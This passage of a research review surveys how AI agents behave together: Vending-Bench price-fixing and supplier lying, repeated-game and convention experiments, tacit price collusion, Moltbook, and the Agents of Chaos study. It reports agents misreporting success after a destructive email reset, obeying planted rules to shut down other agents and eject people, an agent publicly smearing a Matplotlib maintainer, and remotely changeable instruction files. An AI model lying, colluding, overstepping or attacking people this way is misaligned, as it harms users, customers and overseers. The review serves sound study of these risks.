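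The instructions also push agents towards hard dealing. Nobody asked the agents to form cartels, but the standard prompt makes the final bank balance the only measure of success. According to *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company, the prompt in games with Claude Mythos Preview also included a threat to shut down less profitable agents.

### What the field runs can establish

A field run can show that a behavior is possible, and its logs can show the order of events. It can also reveal behavior that few people would have designed an experiment to test, such as agents turning a charity's rejection into an endorsement. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), AI Digest co-founder Binksmith compares the Village to an ecosystem for anthropologists to study. But AI Digest's staff can read only a fraction of what the agents produce and naturally write about the striking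 parts, so their stories don't show how often such behavior occurs. AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts, which others could use to measure this.

Causes are harder to establish, because so much changes at once. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions. Employees also got tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have raised profits even if nothing else had changed. In the Village, AI Digest made one comparison that held the model fixed. It ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 agent in a different harness for four months and noticed no major difference in competence. AI Digest didn't measure this, but its impression suggests that the Village's harness wasn't limiting the model much.

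Newer models earn more in the simulation, but they have not become steadily more honest. Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in solo runs, and GPT-6 Astra about $15,500. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, but the cheaper GPT-6 Sol did.

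Success in the simulation has also not carried over to starting a business from nothing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five real online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 had lost money when the run ended, although 77 hours is very little time for a new business to find customers. Fable's five businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 each, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. Astra, which had spent little on advertising, sold nothing and came first with an average loss of $89.

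## 2024 to 2026: Experiments on how agents model, join and exploit one another

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents agreed on prices and then undercut one another, but so much happens in a simulated year that it is hard to trace a broken agreement to one cause. In simpler laboratory games, an agent repeatedly picks one of a few moves and sees the result, and the experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as how many past rounds the agent sees or who it is playing.

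### What memory does in a repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that after every round there is a chance $\delta$ of another one, and that both players follow a harsh rule: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A player that always cooperates expects

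$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A player that defects gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round:

$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

If the chance of another round is 99%, cooperating is worth 300 points and defecting 104.

The threat works only if the players remember past moves. Without memory, a defection has no consequences, and defecting is again the best choice. One round of memory is enough, because a player can carry out the same threat by cooperating only if both players cooperated in the last round. In theory, then, a longer history is unnecessary here and should do no harm. The calculation shows only that cooperation can last, since two players who always defect also have no reason to change.

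### When more memory means less cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested this with seven open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of one model played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game or the traveller's dilemma, in which the player who claims less money gets a bonus. A game lasted up to 500 rounds, and the agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. The harness showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds. Each combination had three runs, and these are some of the cooperation rates:

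| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 73% | 75% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cooperation was mostly low without memory and rose sharply once agents could remember one or two rounds, as the theory predicts. With longer memory, it declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

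Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an occasional defection sets off retaliation, and a long history keeps both in the prompt for dozens of rounds, where the model tends to continue the pattern. Arike and colleagues suspected similar copying in their investment agents. As the history grew, words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common in the agents' written reasoning, but words about trust and lasting cooperation became rarer. Word counts are limited evidence, but they suggest that the agents lost sight of the future benefits of cooperation more than they became suspicious.

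Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of history in the trust game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, to separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so prompt length is not the main problem. The test doesn't prove that the agents were copying a pattern, because an agent that returned the treatment it remembered would also cooperate after 78 cooperative rounds.

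Reasoning before moving often reduced cooperation. The effect on Llama-3.3-70B was largest in the trust game, where, with 80 visible rounds, it cooperated in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first and in 100% when it gave only its move. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game collapsed even without reasoning. Its average reward fell from 9.9 with two visible rounds to 4.4 with 80, while the reward for mutual cooperation is 10. Without reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B also cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma when it had no memory. The threat of retaliation can't explain that, so cooperating was probably the model's default.

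As a remedy, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose in three games not used in training, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma. They selected the examples for their reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have partly learned to cooperate regardless of what its partner does, which works well among copies but badly against a defector. Testing it against a partner that always defects would help show whether this happened.

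More history helped in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, where agents learned about a stranger's reputation from it. In Liu and colleagues' games, each extra round mostly added detail about a familiar partner, including past conflicts.

### How conventions form and fall

Agents could gain by exploiting each other in these games, but in a coordination game they gain only by matching each other's choices. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play such a game. The harness repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and the prompt didn't mention a larger group.

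With each of the four models, groups settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when agents showed no preference on their first move. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1, using only the letters Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move and 48.7% on their second, neither reliably different from half, but 56.3% on their third. By then many agents had failed twice, and the model treated mirror-image histories differently. Agents that had played M against Q, then Q against M, went back to M 85% of the time, while agents with the opposite history went back to Q only 45% of the time.

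Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that arises without individual bias, but the model did have a bias when its memory contained certain histories. Repeated encounters produced those histories and turned the small lead into agreement. A developer could find the bias by testing one agent with a range of invented histories, but would miss it by testing the agent only with an empty memory.

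The researchers then tried to overturn conventions. They started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to win over the rest depended on the model and the starting letter, ranging from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Comparable experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

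This meets the test for a convention, because the agents switched once enough of the others did. But the thresholds don't apply directly to working agents. For most models, a group had 30 rounds to switch, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Working agents also usually remember more than five encounters.

Agents can come to agree even when they gain nothing from it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a 2026 study in which the computational social scientist Giordano De Marzo and colleagues tested ten Claude, GPT and Llama models. The researchers started each agent on one of two meaningless options. The agents then took turns looking at everyone else's current choice and choosing again, with no memory, reward or instruction to agree. Most models tended to choose the more popular option, and small leads often grew until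 the whole group agreed.

All ten models followed the same mathematical pattern, which also describes how atoms align in a magnet. In the simplest version of the magnet model, the chance of choosing option A is

$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(\beta m)\big)$$

where $m$ is the share of the group on A minus the share on B, and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose 60% have chosen A, so that $m = 0.2$. If $\beta = 2$, the next agent chooses A with a probability of 69%, and the lead tends to grow. If $\beta = 0.5$, the probability is 55%, and the lead tends to shrink.

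De Marzo and colleagues used the measured pull of the majority to estimate how large a group could be and still agree. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. This is conformity rather than cooperation, because the agents copied the majority for no reward and didn't need to know what the others wanted. De Marzo warned that such conformity could lead a group of individually well-behaved agents into a stable but harmful state.

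### Testing for coordination beyond the members

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which copying does not help. Ten instances of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents receive no information about one another's guesses or the size of the group. Their only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low.

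Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 100, and each guesses 12. The total is 120, so they all drop to 8. The total is then 80, so they all go back up. If five stay at 12 and the other five drop to 8, the total is 100. To succeed, the agents have to behave differently from one another in complementary ways.

Riedl measured this with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. One of the scores is

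$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess lies from an equal share of the target. $S$ is positive when the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, even when their separate predictive contributions are added together. For example, if a prize depends on whether two coins match, seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the prize unless you also see the other.

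Agents that only react to the same feedback can also look coordinated. Riedl therefore compared each score with scores from data scrambled either by mixing up which agent made which guess or by misaligning the agents' timelines.

The experiment tested 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, invented personalities, and personalities plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. In every condition, the groups taken together scored above chance on $S$. Only 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual significance test, and about 5% would pass by luck, so the above-chance result depends on pooling the groups.

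Riedl also measured how well any three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error, and this showed a clearer contrast between the conditions. The value was close to zero with plain instructions and with personalities alone, but clearly positive when agents with personalities were also told to think about others. In those groups, however, the third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair already predicted, so the agents seem to have followed a shared pattern more than they contributed separate information. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The extra instruction therefore changed how the guesses fitted together without clearly making the groups better at the game.

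*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's experiment as a way to check the common claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl points out that very simple systems can produce a high score, so a high score doesn't imply sophisticated thinking. Thinking about others can also backfire, as when some agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 got stuck in endless loops trying to reconcile their own strategy with the group's confusing feedback.

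### Telling an agent that it is playing itself

If agents form expectations about a partner, their behavior should depend on who they think the partner is. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this by varying only who the agents thought they were playing with. In each of 20 rounds, two agents each received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly, so an agent got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed. Contributing nothing was the selfish choice, but each agent earned 16 points a round if both contributed everything and only 10 if neither contributed.

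GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Long and Teplica told the agents half the time that they were playing "another AI agent" and half the time, falsely, that they were playing themselves. The first study repeated this statement every round and asked for reasoning before each move. The second used new wording and left out the reminders and the request for reasoning. The table gives the average change in contributions, in points per round, when agents were told they were playing themselves rather than another AI agent.

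| Model | Told to serve the group: first study | Second study | Told to be selfish: first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The increase among selfish agents in the first study makes sense if an agent expects its copy to reach the same decision. Both players then get either 16 points or 10, and even a selfish player prefers 16. Some agents remarked that both players had similar reasoning abilities, but most did not. This explanation also can't account for why agents told to serve the group gave less.

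Most of the effect disappeared in the second study, and for two of the selfish models it reversed. In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. Sonnet 4 agents instructed to serve the group gave up to 2.5 points more when told about the copies, the opposite of their reaction in the first study. Repeating the opponent's name every round may have made the agents wary. In one game, Sonnet 4 counted the reminders and took them as a sign of competition.

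The label changes behaviour, often from the first move. But its effect depends so heavily on the wording that these games are weak evidence that agents have a stable idea of what a copy will do. They also don't test whether an agent can recognise a copy from its play, because Long and Teplica told each agent its partner's name.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

The Vending-Bench agents could email each other to fix prices, but the agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) could not message each other. Two GPT-4 agents each set one firm's price in each of 300 periods. Each saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods. Each also wrote down plans and insights, which the harness put into its next prompt. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating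 with the competitor or of the competitor being an AI.

To know whether prices are too high, one needs to know what competition would produce. The researchers got this from an artificial market whose rules the agents never saw. In its basic version, making a unit costs 1, and firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units at price $p_i$. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. It works out at about 1.47, and each firm earns 22.3. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.7 from each.

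A firm charging 1.92 could earn about 41.2 for one period by cutting its price to 1.66. If the competitor then returned to the competitive price for good, the condition for repeated games would be

$$\delta \ge \frac{41.2 - 33.7}{41.2 - 22.3} \approx 0.4$$

High prices are therefore sustainable here in theory if each agent expects the other to retaliate.

The agents kept prices above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other encouraged it to experiment and reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked them, agents with the first version also said that lower prices sell more, so lack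 of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers rewound runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights and let it set the next price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, and fell by 0.038 when the inserted sentence was about undercutting instead. Deleting the insights can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the content of the plan affected prices. The changes were small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but each came from only one sentence over one period.

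Agents also responded to each other's prices. With the more profitable instructions, a competitor's one-dollar price cut was followed by a cut of about 10 cents in the next period, compared with 2 cents with the other instructions. That is much milder than permanent retaliation, so fear of a price war may hold prices up more than actual punishment does. These results came from GPT-4, now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in a 2026 update that they also hold for GPT-5.2.

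"Collusion" here means only that algorithms reached prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. The agents made no agreement, and each could have been following advice about price wars it had learned in training, but customers still pay the higher price.

### Recalled game theory and unfamiliar rules

In most of these experiments, an agent might recall how people usually play without forming any expectation about its particular partner, because textbooks are full of prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and price wars.

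Some of the designs limit how much recall can explain. Ashery and colleagues repeated their convention experiment with random six-character strings in place of letters, and groups still favoured particular strings, though the agents could not have learned from a textbook which one to choose. When Liu and colleagues and Fish and colleagues changed the history or the plan but kept the model and the game fixed, behaviour changed too, so the agents were not just reciting one fixed answer. But a recalled strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, also responds to history. Better evidence would be an agent that works out an unfamiliar game for itself and then treats different partners differently.

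*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this. It used two small worlds with hidden rules. In one, apples grow only while somebody cleans a shared river, and agents must discover which ordered pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. There are 57,657,600 possible sets of tool rules. In the other, an eaten apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby, and agents aren't told how an apple's value and regrowth depend on its colour and ripeness. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps each under the same rules. They couldn't talk, but they could see nearby agents, and each carried its own notes from trial to trial.

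Teams of five copies learned many of the rules, and almost every model did better at the river in the second trial than in the first. But in nearly every team, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. One agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Some of this was a useful division of labour. Claude Opus 5.5 agents watched which tools the others carried and chose complementary ones, and their cleaning and rewards stayed high. Other teams, including those running on GPT-6 Sol, cleaned less and earned less.

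In the orchard, every team eventually ate the last apple. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 lasted longest because the agents worked out that they should wait for the apples to regrow, but they held back less after the second trial. One agent, whose rivals were copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

Guo and colleagues then put Opus 5.5 with four different models under the same hidden rules. At the river, it responded to the others' not cleaning by doing a growing share of the work itself. Its reward fell far below what it had earned with copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained most. In the orchard, it stopped leaving apples to regrow because the others ate them. Its reward dropped to their level, and the orchard died as quickly as it did for the weaker teams.

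Opus 5.5 could not have learned either world's hidden rules from a textbook, and it behaved differently with different agents. This is good evidence that it adjusts to what particular agents do. However, it may still have learned from training that others will take whatever you leave, and each condition had only three runs. The notes are also weaker evidence than the actions, because nobody tested the effect of replacing them, as Fish and colleagues did with the pricing plans. Deleting the line about rivals before the third orchard trial would show how much of the lost restraint came from the agents' own notes.

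## January to March 2026: Personal agents meet on the open internet

Early in 2026, thousands of people connected persistent agents to a public forum. Unlike in laboratory games, where researchers choose the players and write the rules, nobody controlled which agents met or what their owners had told them to do. It was the largest public gathering of agents up to then, but the evidence from it is unusually hard to interpret because people could write or prompt the posts themselves.

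### OpenClaw and its editable identity file

Most of these agents ran on OpenClaw, a free harness that the programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. The owner picks a model and talks to the agent through an ordinary messaging app. The agent can run commands and browse the web, and the owner can give it access to email, calendars and files.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in plain text files. One, SOUL.md, sets out its personality, and others hold its operating instructions, its name and facts about its owner. The harness puts these files into every prompt. What the agent learns goes into a long-term memory file and daily logs, which it can search. Before compacting a long history, the harness prompts the agent to save anything important.

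An OpenClaw agent can also act without receiving a message. By default, the harness wakes it every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. OpenClaw calls this regular wake-up a heartbeat. Scheduled jobs can also start the agent at set times.

The agent can edit all of these files, including its own personality and instructions, and this closes a self-feedback loop. If $I_t$ is the identity file at step $t$, the basic loop becomes

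$$c_t = H(g,\, o_t,\, I_t,\, R(M_t, o_t)), \qquad I_{t+1} = U(I_t, a_t)$$

The identity file is in every context, whereas an ordinary memory affects the agent only when a search retrieves it. One changed line in the file can therefore influence everything the agent does afterwards, including its later edits to the file. Suppose the file says "be direct", and the owner praises a blunt code review. The agent adds "don't back down when you're right". In the next dispute it argues for longer, and if that goes well it may add something stronger. All of this can happen without the owner reading the file.

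### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topical communities ("submolts"), except that only agents are supposed to post. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about lobsters and planning a secret language, and screenshots of their posts spread around the world. Meta bought the site on 10 March.

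The site's membership figures overstate its activity. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 2 February the site listed about 1.6 million agents, but only 20,894 had ever posted.

An agent joined Moltbook by installing a file of instructions from the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that this file had the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. Every 30 minutes, the agent then downloaded a second file from Moltbook's server and followed it step by step. Moltbook's staff could change what thousands of agents did at their next check by editing the second file.

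Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of these files to identify six changes in 40 days. Firm rules, such as a limit on posting, changed behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. Daily posts halved after a redesign of the checklist at the start of March. These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, and interest in the site was falling anyway. But falling interest alone does not easily explain the difference between the effects of advice and checklist steps.

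### What the agents posted

Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the first 61 days and found that 62.8% were token transactions, not messages meant to be read. Most of these were short commands that claimed units of a cryptocurrency. Outside developers had introduced the scheme, and owners set their agents to take part. On the busiest day, 9 February, token transactions made up 96% of posts.

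Of the 815,779 remaining posts, roughly 29% were about AI agents and their tools, 11% about cryptocurrency and 9% about Moltbook itself. Consciousness, identity and memory, the subjects that made the headlines, accounted for 7%.

The agents rarely held conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 93.5% of comments in the site's first three and a half days received no reply. Over 61 days, Ayan measured an average reply depth of 1.03, where 1 is a direct reply to a post and 2 is a reply to a comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. All three studies collected comments through an interface that caps the number of comments it returns per post, so they may have missed some deeper exchanges.

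Comments did usually relate to the post. Ayan scored the similarity in meaning between posts and their comments, and the average was 0.182, compared with 0.117 for random pairs. The difference is small, but it shows that many agents were responding to what they had read.

Much of the apparent imitation was plain copying. Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages were exact duplicates, and that seven texts, several of them cryptocurrency advertisements, made up 16.1% of all messages. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found a similar rate among posts from the first 12 days, with 32.9% duplicated in both title and body. Agents picking up one another's phrases would probably have produced many near-copies too, but among Holtz's distinct messages, only 0.2% of sampled pairs shared more than half of their combined vocabulary. This looks more like scripts posting fixed texts than agents imitating one another.

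### Complaints, upvotes and influence

The flood of token posts let researchers see whether agents would defend a community's customs. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, examined communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and found 886 posts discussing the tokens. About a third were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (the token commands are written in JSON). Some of the complaints came from communities that the token posts had never reached.

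Feng and colleagues call these complaints norm enforcement, but their study did not test whether the complaints reduced the number of token posts. Agents also barely used downvotes, the site's tool for showing disapproval. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected received one. A model trained on a lot of Reddit text may also complain about spam because people do, whether or not it predicts that other agents will respond.

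Findings differ on whether upvotes changed the agents. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts with its public self-description, before and after its most popular post. For 71% of 9,214 agents, the later posts matched the description less well. But similarity was falling during agents' first week anyway, and the test had no comparison group to show how much it would have fallen without the upvotes. Token commands made up 57% of the posts in the dataset. If the test included them, an agent that started claiming tokens would have seemed to drift from its persona.

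Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used a better control in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They split each agent's posts into consecutive batches (of ten, for example) and checked whether each batch was closer to the best-received posts of the previous batch than to the worst-received ones. They then shuffled the scores and repeated the test. The results were nearly identical, so there was no sign that agents adjusted their subjects or wording to suit the votes. Agents' posts also didn't become more like the posts they had commented on. The method needs a long posting history, so it covers only prolific agents, whose writing also changed the least.

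Missing memories may explain much of this lack of influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents on Moltbook as having no persistent memory across sessions, although OpenClaw provides it. The line that Moltbook added to an agent's checklist recorded only the time of the last visit. An agent that saved nothing else would not remember its earlier conversations and upvotes on its next visit. If so, the lack of influence is little evidence of how agents that keep such records would behave. Researchers could test this by having some agents save each exchange and seeing whether they return to their threads more often.

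### Who was really posting?

People could influence Moltbook by posting through an agent's account, telling an agent what to write about, or writing its identity file and leaving the rest to the agent. The site did little to prevent people from posting through agents' accounts. Security researchers found that its unprotected database let anyone post as any agent, and that about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents.

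*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a Moltbook agent as closer to "a programmable persona than an independent actor", because its owner's files determine its beliefs and manner. This is a good reason not to assume that a hostile post expresses the agent's own intention. But the existence of instructions does not settle the question, since Smallville's agents also started from descriptions written by people. The answer depends on how much of the particular post came from the owner.

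Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompting it would make the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals}}{\text{average interval}}$$

Intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts have a coefficient of variation of 0.18. Intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a coefficient of 1.44. Li classed authors below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of all authors had posted too little to classify.

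These figures are much less certain than they look. An agent that wakes regularly but posts on a random half of its visits has a CoV of about 0.71, so Li's method would not class it as autonomous. Moltbook also went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. An agent with ten intervals of 4 hours and one of 44 would score 1.5, which counts as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown. The method can also class human posts as autonomous, since a person can easily schedule a script to post a prepared text every four hours.

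Li's main check on the method was the shutdown, after which every agent needed a new access key that its owner had to set up. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that people were operating those accounts. But Li also explains a rise in regular posting over the first three days by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual setup and so resumed before people returned. These explanations contradict each other, and Li had no set of accounts known to be human-run or autonomous on which to test the method.

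Li then traced six famous themes to their first appearance. The authors who first posted about consciousness, the lobster religion and cryptocurrency had irregular timing, and the first anti-human manifesto came from an author in the middle group. Li could not classify the other two authors by timing. None of the four classified authors was in the clearly autonomous group, but only 15.3% of authors were, so four authors picked at random would all fall outside it about half the time.

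Other evidence for human involvement is stronger. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The phrase "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister, appeared in Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's early data, almost all on one day and often seconds apart on the same post.

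Agents also resembled their owners in more ordinary ways. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared 43 features, such as subjects, mood and sentence length. Agents were more similar to their own owners than to random users, even when they had no public self-description. Luo and colleagues suggest that agents pick up these traits through everyday use. But an agent without a public description can still have a detailed private SOUL.md, so deliberate instructions remain a possible cause. In the same study, 34.6% of agents revealed personal information about their owners, such as their job, health or finances.

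Nobody has a reliable way to identify human-written posts, so they can't all be removed from the data. Removing the obvious spam doesn't change the finding that conversation was shallow. Of all the comments Ayan collected, 6.6% were replies to other comments, and 83.7% were on posts other than token transactions. Even if every nested reply were on those posts, nested replies would make up only 7.9% of the comments there. Removing the four flooding accounts from Li's data would raise the share from about 6% to roughly 9%. The finding that the checklist affected behaviour also holds, since it doesn't depend on who wrote any single post. But the claim that agents founded a religion or turned against people on their own is not well supported, because it rests on a few posts of doubtful origin.

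### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues could observe agents more closely because they ran them themselves and kept the logs. In February 2026, they set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, persistent storage and access to the chat service Discord, where it could talk to its owner, other people and in some cases other agents. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them fail. The study reports eleven main case studies and several failed attempts.

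The agents showed less initiative than the stories from Moltbook suggest. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. When an owner asked one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering the same messages because it hadn't been told when to stop. Restricting it to unread messages solved the problem.

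In one failure, a researcher who didn't own Ash gave it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash let slip that a secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under pressure, and after asking for confirmation, it reset its whole local email setup and wrongly reported success. The reset cut off Ash's access to the account, which hurt its owner, but the email was still on the provider's server.

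In a second case, a non-owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server, and the agent saved a link to the document in its memory. The non-owner, who could still edit the document, later added harmful rules. The agent followed them, tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the server. It also shared the document with other agents without being asked. The saved link never changed, so checking the agent's files for edits would not have revealed the problem.

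The agents also helped each other resist manipulation. When a researcher made similar suspicious requests to Doug and Mira, Doug noticed the pattern and warned Mira, and the two agreed to be more careful. In another attempt, someone posing as their owner claimed that the owner's Discord account had been compromised. Doug and Mira rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it through that same account, which would have misled them both if it really had been compromised. Each also treated the other's agreement as further support, even though both had relied on the same check.

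These cases show what can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures and gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

### The Matplotlib incident

Also in February, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted people, not autonomous agents, to take on such tasks. The agent looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It later posted an apology.

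Shambaugh wrote about the affair on his blog, and the agent's operator then came forward anonymously. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and released the agent's SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a programming "God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. The operator could not say when some lines had been added, and suspected that the file had changed after the agent joined Moltbook.

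If that is true, the incident may be a real case of the loop in which an agent strengthens its own character and then acts on it. But the operator was anonymous and had good reason to play down their part, and a person could have written or requested the post. The file's wording is a plausible cause either way, since a model told never to stand down is more likely to treat a rejection as a fight. Testing the same model on the same rejection with and without those lines would show how much they mattered. Dated copies of the file would be needed to find out who wrote them.

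## 2026: Simulated societies that run for weeks

In 2026 several teams built simulated societies that ran for days or weeks, as the AI Village does, but started from a state the teams could restore. They could rerun a society with a different model, or rerun it unchanged to see how much varied by chance, which nobody can do with Moltbook.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents and more than 40 locations. Four copies each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The roles, rules, tools and starting resources were the same in every copy.

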